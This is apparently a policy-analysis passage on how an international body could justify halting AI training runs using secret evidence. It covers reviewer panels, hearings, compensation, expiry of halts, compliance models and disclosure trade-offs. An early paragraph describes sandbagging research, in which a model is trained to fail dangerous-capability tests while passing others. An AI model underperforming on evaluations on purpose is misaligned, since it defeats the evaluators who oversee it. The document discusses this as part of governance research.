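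The best argument for secret criteria is that developers will aim just below a published threshold. Chipmakers have already done this. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later officials rewrote the rule to cover the A800. By then, DeepSeek had legally obtained another slowed chip, the H800, which it used to train DeepSeek-V3.

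Capability thresholds may be even easier to evade. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that developers can make a model do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge without lowering its scores on other tests. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to fail them.

A halting body could publish the kind of trial and the margin that triggers a halt, but keep the laboratory tasks secret and change them often, much as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam. It might also reserve the power to act on dangers that its criteria had missed. That would make evasion harder, but every use of the power would look like the arbitrary decision that criteria are supposed to prevent. To limit the damage, the body could end such a halt after a few weeks unless it had published a new criterion by then.

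Published reasons can also reveal dangerous information. If the body wrote that the model solved the step where amateurs normally fail, it would tell attackers which step to ask about. The NSA's advice in December shows how little information an expert needs, since an engineer used it to work out which encryption was probably weak. Publishing an overall success rate is much safer than publishing a rate for each step.

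Published reasons can become boilerplate. Once officials learn which phrases satisfy judges, they can attach the same phrases to every order. They can write "the Body has carefully considered all available information" just as easily when the finding is false as when it is true, so by the arithmetic used earlier for scientists, readers should ignore it. Inventing exact numbers is riskier, because a leak or a repeated trial could expose them.

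### One halt, three notices

Suppose that the halting body has tested a model on 120 volunteers and wants to stop all large training runs. It could announce only its conclusion (all the notices and figures here are invented):

> An AI model now in training gives decisive help with making a biological weapon. All training runs above 10^26 FLOP must stop on 1 March. The evidence is secret.

It could add the criterion that it published two years earlier:

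> Under Criterion 4, the Body orders a halt if a model raises the rate at which volunteers without specialist training complete a set of laboratory tasks by at least 30 percentage points. The trial must include at least 100 volunteers and establish that margin with 95 per cent confidence. This model meets Criterion 4.

Or it could add its reasons and its grounds for withholding the rest:

> Staff from institutes in three countries ran the trial in January. Volunteers were randomly assigned to use the model or only the internet. Of the 60 who used the model, 36 completed the tasks, compared with 6 of the 60 who had only the internet. The evidence included no intelligence reports. We are withholding the list of tasks and the volunteers' conversations with the model because both contain instructions that would help an attacker. The halt will end when a repeat trial with new safeguards no longer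 meets Criterion 4.

The table shows what each addition would let people check.

| | Conclusion only | With the criterion | With reasons and grounds for withholding too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state | Whether the order covers its developers | Whether the treaty allows a halt on this ground | Whether a rival's spies supplied the evidence, and whose scientists ran the trial |
| A developer | What it must stop | Whether its own models would meet the same criterion | Whether its own trial gives similar numbers, and what would end the halt |
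| A scientist | Nothing about the danger | Whether the criterion is a sensible measure of danger | Whether the design is sound and the numbers meet the criterion |

A scientist could do the last of these checks in a minute. The success rates are 60 and 10 per cent, a margin of 50 points. The standard error, which measures how much the margin might vary by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4/60 + 0.1 × 0.9/60) ≈ 0.074,

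or 7.4 points. Allowing for chance at the 95 per cent level means going about two standard errors either way, which gives a range of roughly 35 to 65 points. All of it lies above 30, so the finding follows from the numbers. With 20 volunteers in each group, the same success rates would give a range of about 25 to 75 points and the finding would fail. Nobody could discover that from the shorter notices.

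The notice giving only the conclusion would plainly fail the test in *A and Others*. The notice that added the criterion would probably fail too, because the developer cannot answer a bare assertion like "this model meets Criterion 4". The longest notice would probably pass. But if the evidence had been an informant's report, the body could have published little more than the criterion.

Readers of even the longest notice must still trust that 36 people succeeded, that they were amateurs and that the tasks were as hard as the body claims. The body could have invented all of it, but only if 120 volunteers and the staff of three institutes kept quiet. The developer could run its own trial, but if only 12 of its 60 volunteers succeeded, the public would have two sets of numbers from two interested parties. Someone both sides trusted would then have to read the conversations.

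## Which other procedures win back acceptance, and from whom?

Besides publishing its reasons and allowing outside review, a halting body could let rival or affected states choose the reviewers, give the developer a hearing, apply the halt to every developer, make the halt expire automatically, or pay for the resulting losses. These procedures appeal to different people, and most take time that may not be available when a training run is dangerous.

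### Whose endorsement is worth having

People who cannot see the evidence can rely on someone who has seen it. The UN Ombudsperson seems to have satisfied courts this way, and Leal and Musgrave's respondents believed independent experts more readily than intelligence agencies. But independence from the halting body may not be enough. A Chinese official might expect a panel of British and Canadian scientists to approve any finding that the US government wanted.

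Suppose this official gives the finding a 30 per cent chance of being true, and thinks a friendly panel would endorse a true finding 90 per cent of the time and a false one 60 per cent of the time (all the figures are invented). By Bayes' rule, the formula used earlier for scientists, the panel's endorsement should raise the official's belief to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39 per cent.

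Now suppose the panel includes the official's own experts, and would endorse a true finding 80 per cent of the time and a false one 10 per cent of the time. Its endorsement should raise belief to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77 per cent.

The panel with the official's experts is less likely than the friendly panel to endorse a true finding, but its endorsement is far more persuasive because it would rarely endorse a false one. It is eight times as likely to endorse a true finding as a false one, while the friendly panel is only 1.5 times as likely.

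The same formula gives the official's belief if a panel refuses to endorse the finding. The table also includes a reviewer who objects to almost everything.

| Reviewer | Endorses a true finding | Endorses a false finding | Belief after endorsement | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly panel | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Panel with the official's own experts | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
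| Habitual objector | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

The habitual objector's endorsement would be the most persuasive, but the objector would endorse only one in five of the halting body's true findings. The friendly panel has the opposite problem, since its endorsement adds little but its refusal does great damage.

### Votes in the Security Council

Governments often ask the UN Security Council to approve a war that they could fight without its approval. Thompson (2006) argued in *Coercion through IOs* that they do so partly to inform foreign leaders and publics about what the attacker intends and what is likely to follow. The Council's approval is evidence about both because its members want different things.

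American history fits this argument. *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter, 2004) studied military disputes from 1945 to 2001 and found that Council support added up to 9 points to the usual rise in the president's approval. *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy* (Chapman, 2009) found that the rise with Council support was larger when the veto-holders' foreign policy preferences were further from those of the United States. But presidents may have found it easier to get the Council's backing for wars that the public already liked.

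Matsumura and Tago (2019), in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, ran experiments that avoid this problem. In 2014 they surveyed 2,149 people in Japan, who read about a Middle Eastern government that was killing demonstrators. In the scenario, the United States asked the Council to authorise an intervention and went ahead whatever the Council did. The table shows how many respondents approved.

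| What happened in the Council | Approved of the US action |
|---|---|
| All members supported it | 52% |
| Russia vetoed it | 51% |
| China vetoed it | 48% |
| Britain vetoed it | 41% |
| France vetoed it | 38% |
| The United States withdrew its request | 36% |

A Russian or Chinese veto made little difference to approval, as the calculation for a habitual objector predicts, while a veto by an American ally cut approval by 11 to 14 points. A halting body should therefore worry most about a refusal from reviewers expected to agree.

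The experiments gave less support to the idea that an unexpected endorsement is especially persuasive. In 2018 Matsumura and Tago told some respondents that the whole Council had approved and that Chinese and Russian approval was rare. These respondents were no more supportive than those told only that the whole Council had approved. But this was a weak test, because the comparison group also knew that China and Russia had agreed, and many could work out that this was unusual.

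Chu (2025), in *Social Cues*, presents a more serious challenge to the idea that endorsement by likely objectors matters most. Chu asked 1,000 Americans about a US intervention to protect civilians in a foreign civil war. Support was 26.4 points higher when NATO, America's own alliance, approved than when both NATO and the Security Council objected. The Council's approval added only another 4.3 points, which may have been due to chance. If the idea were right, the Council should have influenced support more than NATO did.

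Chu argues that people follow the group they identify with because they care about its norms and about their country's standing in it. In a smaller American sample, NATO's approval added 22.6 points among people who felt close to other NATO countries and 6.9 among the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among 1,839 Egyptians, neither NATO's approval nor the Council's had a significant effect, but the Arab League's added almost 6 points. Of the 103 British members of parliament Chu surveyed, 47 per cent preferred an intervention that only NATO had approved, and 21 per cent preferred one that only the Council had approved.

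These experiments are an imperfect guide to how people would react to a halt because the stories presented the killing of civilians as a fact. An endorsement could show respondents that an intervention was acceptable, but they didn't need it to believe that the crisis was real. After a secret trigger finding, people would mainly doubt the facts, so it should matter more whether the reviewers would have rejected a false finding.

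Thompson's and Chu's explanations both favour a panel with the official's own experts, who belong to the official's group and would resist a false accusation against it. Thompson's theory implies that a panel from neutral countries with no close ties to anyone would be credible to many audiences, but Chu's implies that few people would follow it. Choosing reviewers from each country that has to obey is therefore safer than choosing them from neutral countries.

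Officials may respond to international endorsement more than the public does. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (Busby, Kafura and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on American foreign policy elites. According to a summary from Oxford University Press (2019), multilateral backing raised their support for using force by 15 points on average, more than it raised the public's. But these elites were judging their own country's plans, and they might care less about international approval of an order against an American company.

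### Reviewers chosen by a rival

The World Health Organization (WHO) gives affected states a say in who reviews the evidence. An expert committee advises its director-general on whether an outbreak is an international emergency, and the affected state nominates one of the committee's members (WHO, 2023). Similarly, a state with a case before the International Court of Justice may appoint a judge for that case if the court has no judge of that state's nationality.

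Reviewers chosen by a government tend to side with it. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in 2005 that judges on the International Court of Justice favour the states that appoint them. The practice is still useful because, given this bias, a reviewer's vote against their own government is very strong evidence. But a government could order its experts to reject every finding. Appointing them for long terms, years before any finding, and letting them vote in secret would make such orders harder to enforce.

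Mixed panels are also more likely to split. In two survey experiments, Americans' support for a military intervention was 6 to 10 points higher when the Security Council endorsed it unanimously than when it approved it despite dissent. If a panel upheld a halt by five votes to two, the losing side could quote the dissenters.

If the evidence is hazardous, a rival's scientists might take it home to a weapons programme. The halting body could let them watch a repeat of the trial and count the successes without giving them copies of the volunteers' conversations. They would still learn something dangerous, but less than from the copies.

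### A hearing for the developer

A hearing gives the developer a voice, and the experiment on work targets suggests that even a hearing after the decision makes a procedure seem fairer. The main weakness of a hearing is that the developer may not know what to answer. WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) deal with a similar problem, because WHO sometimes hears of an outbreak from someone other than the government concerned. WHO must ask that government to verify the report before acting on it. It must also share the information with member states, and may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". If the director-general then believes there is an emergency and the government does not agree within 48 hours, the question goes to the expert committee.

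A halting body might adopt the duty to verify, but advance warning is more dangerous here. A developer could use 48 hours' notice to copy the model to another country or hide the chips. A body worried about this would have to hold the hearing after issuing the order.

WHO's procedures also don't guarantee compliance. When WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, it advised against travel restrictions, but dozens of countries imposed them anyway. Its advice was not binding, and those governments feared the virus more than WHO's disapproval. A government that feared losing an AI race might likewise ignore a halt, even if the halting body had listened to it carefully.

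### The same order for everyone

A halt that binds every developer is easier to believe than one that binds a single company, because its sponsors lose money too. Selective orders create distrust. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) attributes the International Criminal Court's low legitimacy among many African governments to the belief that it treats African leaders differently from others.

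Their own experiment compared procedure with performance, meaning what an organisation achieves. In late 2016 they asked about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States how much confidence, from 0 to 10, they had in the UN or the International Monetary Fund. Some first read one favourable sentence about the organisation. The table shows how much each kind of sentence raised confidence.

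| What the sentence was about | Kind of quality | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Helping democracy within countries | Performance | 0.528 |
| Deciding efficiently | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Deciding openly | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Sharing benefits equally | Performance | 0.383 |
| Solving problems | Performance | 0.368 |
| Giving countries an equal say | Procedure | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant, and neither procedure nor performance clearly mattered more. The effects were small, but each came from a single sentence. Efficiency had a larger effect than an equal say, so an inclusive procedure that took months might not increase public acceptance of a halting body.

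The results for security are less favorable to a body that halts AI training. When the sentences were about military conflict, only those on openness and on democracy within countries had a significant effect. The sentence on openness described the UN as holding its meetings about conflicts in public, which a body that relies on secret evidence could rarely do.

Dellmuth and colleagues did not test equal application. Whether countries have an equal say in making a rule is separate from whether officials enforce it equally. Their respondents also had nothing to lose, whereas developers would notice that an order to halt training affects some of them more than others, even if it applies to all of them. It would do the most harm to a company in the middle of a training run and almost none to one that had just finished. It would also preserve the leader's advantage, so a government whose companies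 were behind might call it a trick to keep them there.

### An expiry date

If a halt expires unless renewed, the halting body has to re-examine the danger and explain why the halt should continue. A developer also risks less by obeying a mistaken order. WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless WHO extends them for up to three more. Biersteker and van den Herik compare the UN's procedures for people on sanctions lists. They treat periodic review as part of a fair procedure and find that none of the existing procedures provides it.

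Renewal can become routine, however. WHO declared polio an international emergency in May 2014 and was still extending its recommendations more than ten years later. Officials may also be able to replace a temporary measure with one that has no time limit. The American Society of International Law's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* notes that the rules set no duration for WHO's longer-term recommendations. The director-general still set end dates for those on COVID-19 and mpox.

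If a halt had an expiry date and renewing it needed a fresh decision under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could veto the renewal and allow training to restart everywhere.

Under the Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, the old sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the nuclear deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025 and the sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China called the step invalid. A default rule can therefore prevent a veto from blocking an order without persuading the states that wanted to block it.

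WHO's rules show that states will agree to expiry dates, but not that an expiry date makes anyone more willing to accept an order.

### Paying for the losses

Compensation could work even on a developer that thinks the finding is false. If *C* is what the developer receives for stopping, the earlier rule becomes

*pS* + *D* + *C* > *B* + (1 − *q*)*L*.

A developer that thinks there is no danger (*D* = 0) may still stop if the compensation (*C*) is large enough. Compensation therefore buys compliance without making the halting body more legitimate.

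When governments destroy farm animals to stop a disease, they pay the farmers. In bird flu outbreaks, the US Department of Agriculture pays only for birds still alive when officials value the flock, which gives farmers a reason to report sickness early. A halting body could likewise pay more to a developer that reported an alarming test result itself. But if payments were generous, a developer might start a risky run in the hope of being paid to stop.

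Payment can also make people less willing to cooperate. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people near a proposed nuclear waste site in Switzerland whether they would accept it. About 51 per cent said yes, but only about 25 per cent did when the offer included yearly compensation. They concluded that payment had weakened people's sense of civic duty. A company that answers to shareholders has less civic duty to weaken, but engineers who would have felt a duty to report a hidden training run might become less willing to do so if offered payment. Taxpayers might also resent giving money to rich AI companies.

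Paying only for mistaken orders may be easier to defend. American courts usually require anyone seeking an urgent order, except the federal government, to provide security that pays for the harm if the order turns out to be wrong. A government whose intelligence led to a halt could similarly deposit money that the developer would receive if reviewers rejected the finding. A government that knew its evidence was weak would be less willing to do this, so the deposit would be some evidence that the finding was true. The deposit would have to be large to matter to a great power, but a large deposit might discourage intelligence agencies from sharing real warnings.

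Money would not repair all the damage. Biersteker and van den Herik warn that private firms may keep treating people as risky after the UN has taken them off a sanctions list. Customers might similarly avoid a developer after reviewers had cleared its model.

### Stopping first and reviewing later

A training run could finish while reviewers were still arguing about it. WHO can assemble its experts within days, and even that may be too slow. Its emergency committee was divided over COVID-19 when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and WHO declared an international emergency a week later. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably already met the criteria when the committee first met.

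Courts deal with urgent cases by acting first. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees. A halting body could adopt a similar timetable:

1. On the first day it orders training to stop, publishes its reasons and gives the evidence to a standing panel whose members already have security clearance.
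2. Within three days the developer gets a hearing.
3. After 14 days the halt ends unless the panel has confirmed the finding.

This would largely resolve the conflict for developers, because they can save a half-trained model and continue later. If a company had 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, two idle weeks would cost it about $67 million (invented figures), much less than the $20 billion loss assumed earlier for falling behind a rival.

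An interim order would do less to win over publics and governments, because politicians would take positions on the first day. A leader who had called the finding a foreign plot would find it hard to accept the panel's confirmation two weeks later. The halting body could reduce this problem by announcing at the outset who the reviewers were and when they would report, which would give cautious politicians a reason to wait.

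Reviewers may also find it harder to end a halt than to prevent one. If they let training resume and a disaster followed, people would blame them, but few people would ever learn that a halt had been unnecessary. This is one reason temporary measures can last a long time. Kadi spent 11 years on the UN's list under sanctions that were officially preventive. The treaty could forbid a second interim order based on the same evidence, so that the body could not extend a halt indefinitely by reissuing the order.

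A panel might be able to read the volunteers' conversations in two weeks, since outside cryptographers assessed Anthropic's lattice papers in that time. Before issuing an interim order based on an informant's report, the halting body would need the intelligence agency's consent to show the report to the panel. Otherwise, the halt might lapse while the agency was still deciding.

### What has been tested, and on whom

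In the table below, "tested" means researchers varied the feature, or something close to it, in an experiment and measured how that audience reacted. None of those experiments involved a halt. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from a different audience, a related feature, or real cases where other things also changed. "Unknown" means there is too little evidence to judge. All the tested cells are for publics, mainly because publics are easy to survey, and none are for developers, who would have to stop training.

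| Feature | States | Developers | Scientists | Publics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by outsiders | Inferred, from UN sanctions | Unknown | Inferred, from the lattice papers | Tested, on accusations of cyberattacks |
| Reviewers chosen by rival or affected states | Inferred, from Lockerbie and American elites | Unknown | Unknown | Tested, but only on who endorses a war, with conflicting results |
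| Hearing before or soon after the order | Inferred, from trade and arms talks | Inferred, from managers of subsidiaries | Unknown | Tested, on students set a work target |
| Equal application | Inferred, from the International Criminal Court | Inferred, from managers of subsidiaries | Unknown | Inferred, from the experiment on equal say |
| Automatic expiry | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
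| Compensation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred, from the Swiss waste site, where it backfired |

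## How much lost acceptance can a halt survive, and when is disclosure worth the danger?

Nobody has tested these procedures on developers, so this section uses the model below to estimate how much secrecy would change their behaviour. The model's numbers are invented unless they come from a named source.

### Who complies

A developer or a government complies with a halt if

*pS* + *D* + *G* > *B*.

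*pS* (the expected penalty), *D* (the party's own interest in avoiding a disaster) and *B* (the gain from continuing) mean what they did before, except that *B* now includes not falling behind a rival. The new term, *G*, is the legitimacy the party grants the halting body, measured as the largest gain the party would give up only because it thinks it ought to obey. Hurd would object to adding legitimacy to a sum, but most developers would probably give up only a limited gain out of respect for a new body's authority.

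Outsiders cannot predict the decision exactly, because they do not know the party's estimates or its internal politics. Let *m* be the left side minus the right, in billions of dollars, and let the chance of compliance be 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), which is 50 per cent when the two sides are equal. Suppose secrecy reduces the total of *D* and *G* by $1 billion.

| Party | *pS* | *D* | *G* | *B* | Complies if evidence is published | Complies if it is secret |
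|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly deterred | 12 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Inclined to comply | 7 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 95% | 88% |
| Near the margin | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 8 | 62% | 38% |
| Firmly opposed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The same $1 billion lowers compliance by 24 points near the margin and by less than one point at either extreme. Anthropic was firmly deterred in June, so its doubts about the evidence did not affect whether it switched off its models.

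Research on punishment has found a similar pattern. In *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, Pogarsky (2002) asked 412 students whether they would drive home after drinking. The threat of punishment seemed to influence 62 per cent of them. The other 38 per cent appeared unresponsive, some because they would obey anyway and some because nothing would stop them.

States may have thresholds too. In the game-theory model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a state switches from racing to pausing once it thinks that losing control of AI would be harmful enough. Roussel and colleagues stress that decisions depend on the perceived harm, not the actual harm. Withholding evidence could therefore keep a state racing if it was just below its threshold, but would make no difference to one far above it.

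### When one defector is enough

Scher and colleagues name two threats to their treaty: countries that never join, and secret government projects in countries that do. Either alone could defeat a halt. If *n* developers can do the forbidden training and each independently complies with probability *c*, the chance that all of them comply is *c*^*n*.

| Each developer's chance of complying | All 5 comply | All 10 comply | All 20 comply |
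|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

With five developers, lowering each one's likelihood of complying from 98 to 90 per cent cuts the chance of a complete halt from 90 to 59 per cent, though an eight-point drop would look minor in an opinion survey. A 75 per cent chance of a complete halt requires each developer to be about 94 per cent likely to comply, so a body that starts at 98 per cent must lose less than four points to keep that chance.

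The number of developers may also grow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the computing power needed for a dangerous capability may fall over time, so that more actors can break an agreement.

Real developers would differ in their willingness to comply. If four are each 98 per cent likely to comply and the fifth only 60 per cent, the chance of a complete halt is 55 per cent. Raising the fifth to 70 per cent adds 9 percentage points, while raising one of the others to 99 per cent adds about half a point. If the body can safely brief only one company's experts, it should choose the most reluctant company's.

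### If developers react alike

Developers do not decide independently. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours in September 2026. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that their statements followed a dire warning from a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. Endorsing a slowdown requires much less of a laboratory than stopping a training run, but the episode suggests that they can all respond to the same news.

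If one shared cause decides whether all five developers comply, such as a report that convinces either everyone or no one, the chance of a complete halt is the same as each developer's own chance of complying, 90 per cent. If they decide independently, it is 59 per cent. But a shared cause also raises the chance that all five defy the order, from 1 in 100,000 to 10 per cent.

Developers may also behave alike because they copy each other, which is much less reassuring. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports a pause only if it is a verifiable global freeze that includes China. If each of the five developers has a 10 per cent chance of defying the halt for its own reasons, and the rest resume training as soon as one does, the chance of a complete halt is still only 59 per cent. In the other 41 per cent of cases, all five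 end up training.

### If a partial halt still helps

One defector does less damage if its progress depends on the others. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind the leader that gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of any real country. A defector that was already in the lead would face no such delay.

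Suppose a halt with four of the five developers is worth half as much as a complete one. Raising each developer's chance of complying from 90 to 95 per cent then adds 12 per cent of a complete halt's value. It would add 18 per cent if a single defection made the halt worthless, and only 5 per cent if each developer that stopped contributed a fifth of the value.

A single party can also comply partially. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a state as either defecting or not, but concedes that real behaviour would range from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. Secrecy probably encourages minor violations more than major ones, because a government can excuse minor ones more easily.

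### A rule for disclosure

Let *F* be the chance of a complete halt, *V* its value and *H* the expected harm from one more step of disclosure. The step is worth taking if

(*F* after the step − *F* before it) × *V* > *H*.

If disclosure raises each of five independent developers' chance of complying from 90 to 95 per cent, *F*, the chance that all five comply, rises from 59 to 77 per cent. The body should therefore disclose if the expected harm from disclosure is less than about 18 per cent of the value of a complete halt. If the developers would all comply or all refuse together, the limit is 5 per cent. A cautious body would use the lower figure, since it cannot take back what it has published.

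The benefit of disclosure also depends on the initial level of compliance. Raising compliance from 50 to 55 per cent adds only 2 points to the chance of a complete halt, so disclosure does little for a halt that most developers are likely to defy.

### When the evidence is hazardous

Suppose a complete halt would remove a 10 per cent chance of a man-made pandemic, and the evidence is the volunteers' conversations with the model. Publishing those conversations could cause the same kind of pandemic. Both sides of the rule are therefore measured in percentage points of pandemic risk, and the body does not need to know how many people would die.

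| Step | Each developer's compliance | Added chance of a complete halt | Risk removed | Risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and reasons | 90% → 95% | 18.3 points | 1.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Let vetted outsiders read the conversations | 95% → 97% | 8.5 points | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| Publish everything | 97% → 98% | 4.5 points | 0.5 points | 3 points |

Only the first two steps are worth taking. A body that considered only silence and full publication would find that publication removes 3.1 points of risk but adds 3.3, so it would choose silence and miss both worthwhile steps. If all five developers reacted alike, the second step would only break even, but the first would still be clearly worthwhile.

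If the testers had found a clever way of questioning the model, the body should leave that method out of its reasons. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities from a system, rather than testing for them, could be sensitive to share.

### When the evidence would embarrass a source

Suppose the evidence is an intercepted message, and publishing it would reveal only that one government had been spying on a friendly one. The embarrassment would be tiny compared with 18 per cent of a halt's value, so under the rule the message should be published. The agency that supplied it may still refuse to release it, because its government would suffer all the embarrassment and get only part of the benefit.

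Publication could also reduce the intelligence the body receives in future. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that when the IAEA became better at protecting secrets, states shared more intelligence with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They add that such protection gives the states that hold the intelligence subtle influence, which a rival government would fear.

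The rule can include this loss. Suppose publication raises compliance with the present halt from 90 to 95 per cent, but the loss of tips makes secret training easier and lowers compliance with each later halt from 95 to 93 per cent. Each later halt is then 8 percentage points less likely to be complete. Publication is still worthwhile if the body expects two more halts of equal value, but not if it expects three. A body meant to last decades may do better to show the message to reviewers from several countries and publish only their verdict.

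Disclosure might even lower compliance with the current halt. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken an international order by showing how common they are and making the violator look more threatening. If the message proved that one country had been training in secret, other governments might do the same.

### Could enforcement replace legitimacy?

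If inspectors would catch every violation and the penalties were ruinous, every developer would be deterred and secrecy would do almost no harm. Downs and colleagues provide the theoretical basis for this objection by arguing that demanding agreements need heavy punishment. In their example, two states each start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and a 5 per cent cut holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 per cent.

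Gan's model suggests that deterrence may need less monitoring than one might expect. Each of two countries gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances without the other responding in time. If the other catches it in time, both race and it gets 1. With a chance *x* of being caught, cheating does not pay if

3.2(1 − *x*) + 1*x* ≤ 2.5,

which requires *x* to be at least 32 per cent. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

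However, both countries must first agree to pay for the monitoring. In Gan's example, it costs each country about 0.9, less than the 1.5 each gains when both pause instead of racing. If monitoring cost twice as much, neither would sign. Even at the original cost, the agreement can't be sustained beyond about 19 months, because growing computing power means a cheater could catch up faster. Gan admits that some of the payoffs aren't based on evidence.

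The game also assumes that every finding of cheating is truthful and public. If a finding rests on secret evidence, the other government may not believe it. Suppose it believes such findings only half the time, and never changes its mind. The chance of detection then has to double from 32 to 64 per cent. Monitoring that thorough would lower each country's payoff by about 2.3, well above the 1.5 it gains, so disbelief alone would prevent the agreement. Enforcement therefore cannot fully replace legitimacy, because other governments have to believe a finding before they will act on it.

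Detection is also imperfect. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres using more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not disputes over sovereignty. Scher and Thiergart think verification is feasible but conclude that it would need a great deal of political will and some participation from the monitored countries.

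Force is a poor way to get that participation. Iran has not let IAEA inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). That may be an excuse, but the inspectors know less than they did before the bombing.

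Threats can also reduce voluntary cooperation. Hurd argues that each use of coercion makes people less likely to comply without it next time. Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites evidence from private contracts that outside sanctions may crowd out the parties' own enforcement.

The objection is therefore strongest for a developer whose own government is determined to enforce the halt, and weakest for the great powers, which are hard to punish and must agree to the inspections.

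### What researchers could measure

Some of these quantities are open to measurement, at least in part, and others will remain guesses.

| Quantity | What researchers could measure | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a penalty (*p*) | How often inspectors find data centres hidden as a test | Whether governments would punish their own companies |
| Interest in the halt (*D*) | What officials and engineers say they believe about the danger | What leaders believe privately |
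| Legitimacy (*G*) | Public acceptance of the same halt with and without the evidence | How much money a board would give up out of duty |
| Gain from continuing (*B*) | Revenue from earlier models | The military value of being first |
| Correlation between developers | How they reacted to past warnings | How they would react to an order that cost them billions |
| Harm from disclosure (*H*) | Whether testers learn anything dangerous from a draft statement | Whether an attacker would use it, and which sources would stop talking |
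| Value of a complete halt (*V*) | Very little | Almost all of it |
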